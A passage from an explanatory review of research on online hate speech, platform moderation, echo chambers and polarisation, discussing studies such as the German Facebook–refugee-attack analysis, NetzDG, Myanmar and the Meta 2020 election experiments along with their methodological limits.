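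The post "Refugees are trash" doesn't urge anyone to act, so it probably falls short of incitement under the treaty. A German prosecutor might still charge the author, because German law also punishes malicious contempt that attacks the dignity of part of the population. Meta would probably have removed the post before January 2025, because its rules then protected refugees from dehumanising comparisons. It loosened the rules that month, and The Intercept published leaked training material that listed "Mexican immigrants are trash" as acceptable. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) reports that Perspective gives the post a score of 0.8. It gives a higher score, 0.84, to "These refugees should get out of Germany", which is closer to an ordinary political demand.

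Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025) point out in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* that definitions can differ without being inconsistent, because each has its own purpose. For example, the law can protect a post that a platform's rules prohibit, and two datasets can label the same post differently.

### Abuse, offence and incitement to violence

Abuse is an attack on a person for any reason. Telling a colleague that she is a worthless idiot is abuse, and it becomes hate speech if the insult is about her religion. Offensive language is crude or profane and need not have a target. Incitement to violence is urging people to hurt someone, such as a referee or a politician, who need not belong to a protected group.

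Most hate speech does not call for violence. Tonneau's team sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages from a single day in September 2022. On average 0.29% were hateful, and 0.025% were both hateful and violent.

Software often confuses hate speech with merely offensive language. Among the 0.5% of tweets that the best models scored as most hateful, 38% were only offensive. The models also flagged people who quoted hateful remarks to discuss them. Software can also miss hate speech that contains no swear words, such as a calm post arguing that Jews should not hold public office.

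### Harm to the people targeted

Hate speech can hurt people without leading to violence. People who see it may feel frightened or humiliated, or stop posting. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that it also takes away people's assurance that their neighbours accept them as equals.

Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a typical user with a chronological feed would see one hateful tweet every two days and a violent one every three weeks. This average is a poor guide to what a Muslim politician sees, since she might find dozens of such tweets in her replies on a bad morning.

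Hate speech is often said to cause psychological harm, but the evidence is fairly indirect. Berezin and colleagues draw on psychological research that links threats to a person's social standing with bodily stress, including in people who only witness the threats. Tonneau and colleagues support the link to mental health with the study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges, which measured the effect of the whole site rather than of hate speech alone. Platforms could test for this harm more directly by randomly hiding hateful replies from some of the people who receive them and following up both groups.

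### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

Offline violence is relatively easy to count but hard to trace to a platform. Towns where many people read hateful pages may have more attacks simply because more hateful people live there. Attacks can also prompt hateful posts, so a correlation between the two does not show that the posts caused the attacks.

Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 anti-refugee incidents in 4,466 German municipalities over 111 weeks from January 2015. Most were property damage, but the total included 534 assaults and 225 cases of arson. The economists measured national feeling by counting the posts about refugees each week on the Facebook page of the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). They measured local exposure by the share of residents who were active on that page. In simplified form, their model is:

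attacks = *β* × (local AfD page users × national refugee posts) + town effect + week effect

The town effect accounts for places that are always more violent, and the week effect accounts for news that reaches the whole country. The coefficient *β* measures how much more attacks rise in towns with many AfD page users when the page has many posts about refugees, and the estimate is positive. Bochum and Hannover differ by about one standard deviation in their share of such users. The model predicts that between a quiet week and a heated one, attacks rise more in the city with more users, by an extra 35% of the average rate.

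This could still reflect something else about those towns, so Müller and Schwarz used outages as natural experiments, since an outage cuts people off from Facebook without changing their opinions. During eight major Facebook outages, towns with many AfD page users no longer had a larger rise in attacks when national posts increased. During 313 severe local internet outages, attacks were 70% below the average.

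The outage test is clever, but its result is fragile. At the average rate in the study, 313 town-weeks would contain only about two attacks. Müller and Schwarz repeated the analysis with 500 sets of randomly chosen fake outages, and 97% produced a weaker result. This makes coincidence unlikely, but the estimate still depends on very few attacks.

Critics of a 2018 draft focused on its measure of general Facebook use, the number of local people active on the page of the chocolate spread Nutella. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), relayed technology analyst Ben Thompson's view that the method was suspect. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that no municipal figures on Facebook use existed and that activity on the Nutella page was unrelated to far-right activity. The main results do not depend on this measure because they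 use the AfD page.

A deeper problem is that posts may bring forward attacks that would have happened the following month, in which case Facebook does not increase the total amount of violence. Müller and Schwarz claim only that social media can spread hatred that has other sources. Their study supports that claim, but it does not show how many attacks Germany would have had without Facebook.

### VK and hate crime in Russia

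*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019, revised 2024) examines longer-term effects, using an accident in the history of VK, Russia's equivalent of Facebook. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 while he was a student in St Petersburg, and at first people could join only through a forum at his university. His fellow students then brought in friends and relatives at home, so cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in Durov's years adopted VK earlier and still had more users in 2011. The study also controls for how many older and younger students each city had sent, in case some cities had closer links with the university.

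A study of 625 cities between 2007 and 2015 found that the effect of the social network VK on hate crime depended on earlier support for a nationalist party. Where the party had done best in the 2003 election, 10% more VK users meant 21.7% more victims of hate crime. There was no effect where the party had its lowest support, and no consistent average effect across cities. The pattern was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped people with violent intentions find each other.

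The economists also surveyed 4,447 people using a method that let them admit to prejudice in private. Everyone saw a list of harmless statements and reported only how many they agreed with. For a random half, the list also included a statement about feeling annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities. The difference between the two groups' average counts showed that about 38% agreed with that statement, while 33% said so when asked directly.

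According to the study, a 10% increase in VK users raised hidden agreement by 9.5 percentage points, which is implausibly large. If the same relationship held, doubling the number of users would raise agreement by more than 60 points, taking it past 100%. The survey is therefore better evidence that VK increased prejudice than of the size of the increase.

The hate-crime figures come from a Russian monitoring group, which may have heard about more attacks in cities where people discussed them on VK. Bursztyn's team found that the effect did not shrink when they excluded smaller cities, where this bias should be worst, although the estimates became less precise. The study also measures how many people used VK rather than how much hate speech they saw, so it can't separate the effect of hateful posts from the effect of making it easier to organise.

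### Did Germany's deletion law reduce violence?

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is a more direct test because it targeted the posts themselves. Jiménez Durán and colleagues analysed 811,332 German tweets from 2016 to 2019 containing the word for "refugee". They compared users who had been highly toxic before the law with everyone else. The average toxicity of the highly toxic users' tweets fell by 19%, and that of AfD followers' tweets fell by about 5%. The researchers could see only tweets that were still online, so they could not tell how much of the change came from deletion and how much from users choosing milder words.

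They then compared towns before and after the law. Anti-refugee incidents fell by 1% for each additional standard deviation of AfD Facebook followers in a town. The fall was twice as large for attacks by groups as for attacks by one person. A long-running household survey showed no improvement in attitudes to refugees among social media users. The law seems to have made attacks harder to organise without making anybody more tolerant, which fits the Russian evidence.

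An effect of 1% is small, and this method cannot detect any change that was the same in every town. The economists therefore also built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted mix of 21 other countries chosen to match Germany's earlier record of hate crime. They estimated from this comparison that the law prevented about 250 hate crimes a year. This estimate is less reliable because countries record hate crime differently, and because Germany had just taken in more than a million refugees, so violence might have subsided there even without the law.

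Tonneau's team found that, despite Germany's strict law, hate speech in German was no more likely to disappear from Twitter in 2022 than hate speech in languages not covered by such a law. This is compatible with the earlier finding if the law mainly discouraged people from posting, or if its effect had worn off by then. The German authorities had also fined companies for poor reporting and missing complaint channels rather than for leaving posts up.

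VOX-Pol's *Germany's NetzDG*, an early study of how the law worked, found that it did not lead to the mass deletions its opponents had predicted. Web-traffic estimates suggest that the platforms it covered gained 8.1% more users than they would have without it. This is consistent with hate speech keeping some people away, though nobody asked the new users why they had joined.

### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. A UN fact-finding mission said in 2018 that 10,000 deaths was a conservative estimate and that senior generals should be investigated for genocide.

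For most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet. The UN fact-finding mission called it a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hate and described the company's response as "slow and ineffective". The mission's own investigators came across a post that called a human rights defender a traitor for cooperating with them. They reported it four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post did not break its rules. Users shared or reposted it more than 1,000 times before the company took it down. Reuters found that in early 2015 Facebook had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts.

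A second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, reported in 2024 that the army had secretly run a network of Facebook pages, some of which appeared to be about celebrities or entertainment. It found more than 10,000 hateful posts from the second half of 2017 on 43 pages. Facebook accepted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people using its service to incite violence.

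How much of the violence would have happened anyway remains disputed. The mission's chairman told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", but the mission's written report was more careful and called for an independent examination of how far posts had led to violence. Amnesty International went further in 2022, arguing that Facebook's algorithms had actively promoted hatred of the Rohingya. Its evidence included internal company documents and interviews with survivors, which help show what the company knew and what people saw, but not what the army would have done without Facebook.

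There are good reasons to doubt that Facebook was necessary for the 2017 campaign against the Rohingya. The army had driven out hundreds of thousands of them in 1978 and again in the early 1990s, and mobs attacked them in 2012, when few people in Myanmar were online. The soldiers in 2017 were acting under orders. Facebook may have mattered more by making the campaign popular and encouraging civilians to join in, but nobody has found a natural experiment like the German outages that could measure this. The case that Facebook was negligent is therefore stronger than the case that it caused the violence, because the company left the posts up despite repeated warnings.

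### After the rule changes at X and Meta

Elon Musk completed his purchase of Twitter in October 2022, cut its moderation staff and restored many banned accounts. In a 2025 study of English posts, Hickey and colleagues found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than before the purchase and stayed higher until at least May 2023. The rise had begun shortly before Musk took over.

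*High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) found a similar pattern for antagonism, a broader category that includes attacks on political opponents and the media. Antagonism was already rising in September 2022, before most of Musk's policy changes, so they cannot explain how the increase started, though they may explain why it lasted. Evidence on more recent years is more limited, partly because X ended researchers' free access to its data in 2023.

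In January 2025 Meta changed its rules to allow users to call gay and transgender people mentally ill, and it stopped using software to search for less serious violations. The company reported that in the following three months most kinds of prohibited content were about as common as before, with a small rise in bullying and harassment on Facebook. But Meta counts only posts that break its current rules, so posts that became acceptable in January dropped out of the figures even if just as many people saw them. In June 2025 three campaign groups published a survey of about 7,000 users, most of whom felt less safe, but people who answer such a survey are likely to be worried already. Neither source shows whether hate speech rose. To find out, researchers would need to apply the same definition to samples from before and after the change.

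### Uneven enforcement

Even before Musk's changes, Twitter rarely enforced its policy on hate speech. Tonneau and colleagues sampled one day of tweets and found that 80% of the hateful ones were still online five months later. Hateful tweets disappeared only slightly more often than harmless ones, whereas scams disappeared more often than harmless tweets by 29 percentage points. Calls for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hate speech, and tweets with more engagement were, if anything, less likely to. Twitter changed owners during those five months, but Tonneau's team attributes most of the failure to the earlier management, which had not promptly removed even the most obvious violent hate.

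The team also simulated how far X's moderators could reduce exposure to hate speech if software ranked the posts for them to check. With the staff that X reported in 2023, they could reduce it meaningfully in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. Preventing 80% of exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of annual revenue. These are only simulated results, and they assume that moderators act soon after each post appears, but they suggest that money was a bigger obstacle than technology.

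Critics worry that rules meant to protect minorities can remove their posts, because software tends to flag dialects and reclaimed slurs. Bao and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Takedowns*, found that stricter controls on toxicity encouraged a platform's ideological majority to post and silenced the minority. That minority was political, not ethnic, but the same could happen to any small group whose way of speaking moderators misread.

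The free-speech advocates Jacob Mchangama and Natalie Alkiviadou, whose views the journalist von Wyl reports, add that governments can use such rules against dissidents and minorities. If platforms must delete whatever is illegal offline, Hungary's anti-LGBT law becomes a reason to delete posts by gay people. They also cite the thousands of videos of the Syrian civil war that YouTube's software deleted. Those videos were evidence of violence rather than hate speech, so their deletion is a better argument against careless automation than against hate-speech rules. Mchangama and Alkiviadou would rely entirely on counterspeech, in which other users reply to the hatred. Counterspeech might persuade onlookers, but it would do little to stop a group from arranging an attack, and the German and Russian studies suggest that platforms increase violence most by helping groups do this.

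Both complaints can be true, because a company can leave up most hate speech and still delete the wrong posts. Human reviewers who know the language would reduce both errors. In *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, Müller and Schwarz (2025) call for narrow rules based on existing law and suggest that language models could soften hateful posts instead of deleting them. Softening would keep more of the argument online, but it would attribute words to users that they didn't write, and a politely worded call to drive out a minority would still be hate speech.

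## Echo chambers

"Echo chamber" usually means a setting where people mostly encounter views like their own, but some philosophers reserve the term for groups whose members have also learned to distrust outsiders. The definition affects how researchers look for echo chambers and what a government could do about them.

### From Sunstein to the filter bubble

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the term "echo chamber" to the internet in 2001. He feared that people with so many sources to choose from would pick those they already agreed with, and that like-minded groups would then drift towards extremes. His remedies included publicly funded news sites with a broad range of opinion, where people would come across arguments they had not sought out.

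In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser put more of the blame on software. He argued that Google and Facebook learned what each user liked and hid much of the rest, usually without the user knowing.

These accounts suggest different remedies. If Pariser is right, switching off personalisation should widen what people see, but it would do little for someone who has chosen to follow only people they agree with. Sunstein later added algorithms to his account, and many researchers now treat the two ideas as one. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does the same.

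In *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, Messing (2023) recalls an early study of echo chambers that he and other Facebook researchers published in 2015, while he worked at the company. The study compared the news that people's friends shared with what appeared in their feeds and what they clicked on, and concluded that users' own choices mattered more than the algorithm. Critics objected that Facebook also recommends friends, so its software may already have influenced whose posts were available.

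### Absent voices and distrusted voices

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that most of this debate is about what he calls epistemic bubbles. A bubble leaves out relevant sources, often by accident. For example, people who get their news from Facebook friends usually chose those friends for being funny or kind, but the friends tend to share their politics. People in a bubble can become overconfident as well as ignorant, because hearing the same opinion from several people picked for agreeing with them adds little evidence that it is true.

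Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a group whose members trust insiders far more than outsiders and share beliefs that give them reasons for this distrust. He builds on a study of the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh, whose constant attacks on the mainstream media gave listeners grounds to dismiss its reports before hearing them. Such a group can treat contrary evidence as support. After the "Pizzagate" gunman found no captive children, members of the online forum where the story had grown decided he was a paid actor.

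The distinction matters because most proposed remedies work by changing what people see. The wider range of news proposed in the British White Paper and the EU's feed without profiling might both burst a bubble, but Nguyen thinks such exposure will do nothing for people in an echo chamber, or will strengthen their beliefs. He recommends rebuilding trust, and his example involves personal contact that no regulator can order a platform to arrange. Derek Black, who grew up as a rising star of white nationalist radio, began to change his mind after a Jewish fellow student kept inviting him to dinner.

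Experiments give Nguyen's pessimism only partial support. In one reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues, researchers paid American Twitter users to follow a bot that retweeted the other side. Republicans became substantially more conservative, while Democrats showed no clear change. But in another experiment, described by Messing, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid heavy viewers of Fox News to watch CNN instead. The viewers generally became less polarised in their views, although they disliked the other party as much as before. Nguyen relies on research that included Fox, and if its regular viewers were as closed to outside sources as his theory implies, watching CNN should not have changed their views.

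### One user, three answers

Priya, an invented user, votes for a left-wing party and follows 20 political accounts, 18 of them on the left. In one week her feed shows her 30 news items, 24 of them from left-wing sources. She gets another 90 items elsewhere: 60 from a neutral television bulletin, 18 from a right-wing newspaper at her office and 12 from a left-wing podcast.

| What the researcher counts | From her own side | Total | Share |
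|---|---|---|---|
| Political accounts she follows | 18 | 20 | 90% |
| News items in her feed | 24 | 30 | 80% |
| News items from all sources | 36 | 120 | 30% |

Priya looks isolated if judged by the accounts she follows, yet 70% of her news comes from sources outside her own camp. All three figures are correct, but none shows whether she believes anything in the right-wing newspaper, so none could detect an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense.

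Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, examined a random sample of 1.5 million users. Most followed no politicians, pundits or news organisations, while those who did overwhelmingly preferred their own side. Researchers who map only political accounts will therefore find strong segregation among a minority of users and learn nothing about the majority.

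Measures of the whole news diet can overstate people's exposure to opposing political views, because they count visits to pages such as the football section of a newspaper with different politics. *Ideological self-selection in online news exposure* therefore used machine learning to separate political news from the rest of people's browsing in Europe and the United States.

According to *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, Americans aged 55 and over were five times as likely as those under 25 to have a segregated, right-leaning news diet online, even though they were much less likely to get their news there.

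### How method shapes the finding

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 129 studies of echo chambers on social media and found that 76 supported the idea, 27 had mixed results and 26 gave little or no support. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. In 85 studies, researchers analysed platform data, usually by mapping who follows or reposts whom and using software to find clusters of similar people. These studies mostly found echo chambers. Another 20 were surveys, which mostly asked about people's wider media use and tended not to find echo chambers.

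Network studies and surveys both have a bias. People mainly repost what they agree with, so a map of reposts can show two separate camps even if everyone reads both sides. One study of the Chinese platform Weibo found that reposting drove users apart while commenting brought them closer to consensus. Some researchers also infer people's politics from their connections and then use those politics to explain the connections, which is circular. Survey respondents forget what they have seen and tend to exaggerate how varied it was.

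Findings on who is at risk also differ by method. Surveys suggest that politically engaged people are less likely to be in an echo chamber, while network studies find that the most active users are more likely to be in one.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the findings as a whole support the echo chamber hypothesis. That conclusion seems too strong, because two-thirds of the studies used the method most likely to support it, and journals may be less willing to publish null results. Fifty-four of the studies come from the United States, where the two-party system makes opposing camps easy to find. Few studies looked at TikTok or other short-video services, and hardly any measured distrust of outsiders. The review is good evidence that people on social media interact mostly with others like themselves, but much weaker evidence that they are cut off from other views.

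### Political news on Facebook in 2020

The academics' project with Meta during the 2020 presidential election also gave them data that outsiders could not normally see. In *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) used aggregated data on 208 million American users to compare the political news that could have appeared in people's feeds with what did appear and what people engaged with.

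Their measure is based on an index by the economists Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro. For each item, a researcher works out what share of the audience is conservative, and then calculates

segregation = average share for items that conservatives see − average share for items that liberals see.

The index is 0 if both sides see the same things and 1 if they see nothing in common. Its value depends on what counts as an item. Suppose 100 conservatives watch one YouTube video and 100 liberals watch another. If the item is the website, everyone has visited a site with a half-conservative audience, so the index is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If the item is the video, the conservatives' video has an all-conservative audience and the liberals' video has no conservative viewers, so the index is 1 − 0 = 1.

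González-Bailón and colleagues found high ideological segregation in news audiences. It was higher for the news people saw than for the news available to them, and highest for the news they engaged with. A substantial group of sources had an almost entirely conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent, and these sources carried most of the misinformation. According to AllSides (2023), 97% of the political news pages that Meta's fact-checkers had rated false had more conservative than liberal viewers.

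The claim that Facebook's ranking increased segregation is less certain. In a letter to *Science*, *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), Messing pointed out that the increase appears when the researchers count by website but not when they count by individual story. Counting by story is better because, as in the YouTube example, a website's average can hide two separate audiences. González-Bailón and Lazer replied that ranking did increase segregation in posts from friends and pages, but greatly reduced it in posts from Facebook groups. They added that the all-conservative bubble grew after ranking by either count.

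Messing is right about the overall average, but the reply shows that opposite effects can average out to near zero. Both sides accept that the news available to users was already highly segregated before Facebook ranked it. Most of the separation therefore came from the friends, pages and groups that people were connected to, some of which Facebook had recommended.

### Fewer like-minded posts, the same opinions

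Another study from the same project, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), tested whether reducing like-minded content changes people's opinions. It first measured how much of this content people saw. For the median American user, 50.4% of what they saw came from sources that shared their politics and 14.7% from sources on the other side. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from their own side. These figures include everything a source posted, even non-political posts such as holiday photographs. Only about 7% of what the median user saw was political.

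The researchers then recruited 23,377 users and randomly assigned them to a normal feed or one that ranked like-minded sources lower. The change lasted from late September to late December 2020.

| Source of posts | Normal feed | Altered feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues cut the like-minded content people saw by about a third, though more of what replaced it came from sources in the middle than from opponents. People also interacted more readily with the like-minded posts that remained. After the election, the researchers found no measurable effect on any of their eight main outcomes, which included dislike of the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, which is about the size of the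 shift in opinion Gauthier and colleagues found when they switched on X's algorithm.

This is strong evidence that a modest, temporary change to Facebook's feed would not have made Americans less polarised that autumn, but weaker evidence about echo chambers in general. Participants with the altered feed saw an average of 51 fewer like-minded posts a day. If 7% of those were political, the treatment removed only three or four political posts a day, although the true number was probably higher because participants saw more politics from their own side than most users did. They also still had television and friends, and had already used Facebook for years. Meta was also making emergency changes to the feed during the same election.

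For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content. Increasing it might have had a larger effect, but nobody has tested that on this scale.

Nguyen's theory predicts that more contact with outsiders does not help people who distrust them, which fits this result, but it would also fit a backfire, which he expects in some cases. Researchers could test the theory better by measuring trust directly. For example, they could show people the same claim under the names of different news organisations and see how much their belief depends on the name.

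### Is an echo chamber a harm?

Some philosophers think echo chambers are bad in themselves. *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* (2022) argues that anyone in a bubble or an echo chamber should try to escape. One reason goes back to John Stuart Mill, who thought that people who never hear objections hold even their true beliefs as "dead dogma", without being able to defend them.

Carey and Ventham, in *There is no fresh air*, reply that everybody belongs to many echo chambers and could not manage without them. Members of a university chemistry department share basic beliefs about their subject and reinforce them in every class. An LGBT group does the same with its belief in equality, and it would have little time for its weekly reading group if it had to keep defending that belief to people who rejected it. Carey and Ventham even include the customers of a corner shop, who all believe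 that money can buy goods. This use of the term is too broad, because Nguyen is concerned with groups that discredit outsiders merely for being outsiders, whereas a chemist who dismisses alchemy can explain what is wrong with it.

The department and the LGBT group are better examples, and Nguyen accepts part of the point. He notes that someone who opposed the Nazis' rise in Germany would have been right to distrust most people around them. Distrust of outsiders is harmful mainly when the outsiders deserve to be believed. To identify a harmful echo chamber, a regulator would therefore have to decide who deserves belief, and counting the opinions in someone's feed would not be enough.

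Governments have more reason to act if echo chambers lead to other harms. Nearly a third of the studies in the review by Hartmann and colleagues link echo chambers to polarisation. But most report only correlations, which could arise because people who already dislike the other side seek out their own side.

The link between echo chambers and misinformation has better support. *Network segregation and the propagation of misinformation* reports an experiment in which false stories spread further when people were connected mainly to others with the same politics. In a segregated network, a far-fetched story that flatters one party keeps reaching people who want to believe it, whereas in a mixed network it soon reaches people who find it implausible and don't pass it on. The Facebook experiment adds some support, since the altered feed also reduced posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation,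 from 0.76% to 0.55% of what people saw. Connecting people across party lines might therefore slow the spread of false stories, even if contact with opponents makes some people more hostile.

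## Polarisation

Ideological polarisation, also called issue polarisation, is the distance between political camps' opinions on questions such as immigration, while affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of the people on the other side. The two can change separately, as they did in an experiment in which Fox News viewers watched CNN.

Polarisation is easily confused with echo chambers and hate speech. People can loathe their opponents while reading their posts every day, so a country can be polarised without having many echo chambers. A post calling all Republicans vermin may well add to affective polarisation, but most definitions of hate speech exclude it because supporting a party is not a protected characteristic.

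### Measuring opinion and dislike

Researchers measure ideological polarisation by asking people about policy and seeing how far their answers lean towards their own party's side. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) asked about eight issues, including immigration, policing and mask requirements, in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*.

The usual tool for affective polarisation is the feeling thermometer. People rate each party, or its supporters, from 0 ("very cold or unfavorable") to 100 ("very warm or favorable"), and the researcher subtracts:

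affective polarisation = rating of own side − rating of other side.

Suppose Martin, the invented viewer of videos about migrants, and a neighbour fill in the survey before the hostel opens and again the following spring.

| Respondent | Survey | Own party | Other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin | Before | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Martin | After | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| Neighbour | Before | 80 | 30 | 50 |
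| Neighbour | After | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Martin's gap has doubled, mostly because he has turned against the other party. The neighbour's gap has shrunk by 20 degrees because she is fed up with her own party. She likes her opponents no better than before. Some researchers therefore report only the rating of the other party, and others add further questions. Allcott and colleagues, for example, also asked people how they felt about each party's candidates and how smart they thought its supporters were.

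The same change in an average can also reflect very different changes among individuals. If the average gap in a country falls by 1.5 degrees, the gap may have narrowed slightly for everyone, or by 30 degrees for one person in 20 and not at all for the rest.

For scale, Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. (A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary around the average.) On the thermometer, the gap has widened by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades.

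### Why some division belongs in a democracy

Elections give voters a choice only if the parties differ. In 1950 a committee of the American Political Science Association complained that the Democrats and Republicans were too alike. Campaigns that most people now admire, such as those for women's votes and against racial segregation, divided the public for years. A regulator who treated distance between opinions as a harm would have had to count these campaigns as harmful.

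The better case for calling polarisation a harm is about hostility. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, accept that disagreement and conflict are basic to democracy. In their view, disagreement becomes harmful when it turns into loyalty to one side and hatred of the other. People then become less tolerant and less trusting, they believe their own side's misinformation more readily, and compromise becomes harder. At worst, the hostility can lead to violence. But they acknowledge that other scholars have found only limited evidence linking affective polarisation to political violence or to support for undemocratic behaviour.

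Dislike can also be justified. People have good reason to feel cold towards a party that wants to take away their vote, and feeling thermometer ratings don't show whether coldness comes from a reason like this or from prejudice. A regulator who wants to treat polarisation as a harm therefore needs evidence of what the hostility leads to, as well as evidence that platforms cause it. Most of the research below is about whether platforms cause it.

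### Hearing from the other side

One popular remedy for polarisation is to show people more of what their opponents think. *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018) tested this on Twitter and found that it made Republicans more conservative. The researchers recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who visited the site at least three times a week, and offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups on the other side. Participants did not know in advance what it would post.

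Everyone answered ten policy questions on a seven-point scale before and after. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. Democrats moved 0.02 points to the left, which could easily be chance.

Bail and colleagues also give larger estimates for the Republicans who took more notice: 0.19 points for the 181 who followed the account throughout, and 0.60 for the 53 who correctly answered every weekly question about its posts. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the method assumes that the account had no effect on anyone outside the group. It therefore attributes much the same overall difference to fewer people each time the group is narrowed, and the estimate is bound to rise.

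The study measured opinions, so it does not show that Republicans came to dislike Democrats more. The researchers also could not tell whether the shift was caused by opposing views or just by seeing more political content. The account retweeted prominent political figures, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters, and a friend with different politics might have had a different effect. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that filling people's feeds with posts from the other side's politicians will bring them together.

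### The 2020 election experiments

The academics who worked with Meta during the 2020 presidential election could change the platforms themselves. They recruited participants through invitations at the top of people's feeds. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that about 194,000 people agreed to take part, or 1.3% of those who saw the invitation, and that each feed experiment included some of them.

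*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content on each. On Facebook they saw almost half as much uncivil content, but the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. Their issue polarisation, affective polarisation and political knowledge did not change significantly.

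In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess's team also removed every reshared post from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. Most viral posts spread through reshares, so many critics of Facebook had high hopes for this change. Participants saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on fewer partisan stories. They also knew less about current events. Polarisation did not measurably change. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports the same result when researchers removed political adverts for six weeks. The experiment on like-minded sources also had this result.

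Allcott and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the election. The rest, the control group, received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiment tests the effect of staying off for the remaining five weeks. The $150 payment cut daily use by about 83% compared with the control group.

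People who left Facebook also reported getting political information slightly less often from television and news sites. Their affective polarisation fell by 0.031 standard deviations, and that of people who left Instagram fell by 0.030. Neither fall was statistically significant by the stricter standard the researchers set because testing many outcomes makes chance findings more likely. Issue polarisation hardly changed, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.04 standard deviations.

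Those numbers are small, but the national trend is slow, so a fall of 0.031 after five weeks away from one website would undo about 18 months of it. The real effect could be zero or twice as large.

An earlier experiment paid people to leave Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections. Leaving reduced issue polarisation by 0.10 standard deviations and had no clear effect on dislike of the opposing party. Allcott and colleagues suggest that a presidential election may have exposed people to so much political argument that leaving Facebook made less difference. The two studies also asked about different issues, which alone may explain the different results.

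### Meta's emergency changes

During the 2020 experiments, Meta was changing the feed that the researchers used for comparison. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud, partly by making untrustworthy news less visible. Guess and colleagues did not mention these measures in their paper.

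Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset of links shared at least 100 times and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day and stayed lower until early March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If Bagchi's team is right, a considerable part of that difference came from emergency measures that Meta later withdrew, rather than from the everyday algorithm.

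The two figures are not directly comparable, because the teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the periods only partly overlap. Nobody outside Meta knows exactly when most of the 63 measures began or ended.

Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged that their results might have been different with another ranking system. That is a fair answer to the complaint that they tested only one algorithm, but a less satisfactory one to the Bagchi team's complaint that the algorithm changed halfway through and readers had no way of knowing.

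The criticism is strongest on misinformation, which Bagchi's team measured directly. For polarisation, it means that the experiment compared a chronological feed with an algorithm that, for at least part of the time, showed less untrustworthy news than usual, so the null result is weak evidence about the algorithm's effect in an ordinary month. The criticism matters much less for the study of people who left Facebook, because Meta reactivated their accounts on 4 November, the day after the election, when the fall in untrustworthy news had only just begun.

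Meta could not block publication of the studies, and the academics had the final say on the analysis. Michael Wagner, the professor who evaluated the collaboration from inside, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that affected the researchers' independence. Later researchers avoided this problem by working without the platforms.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

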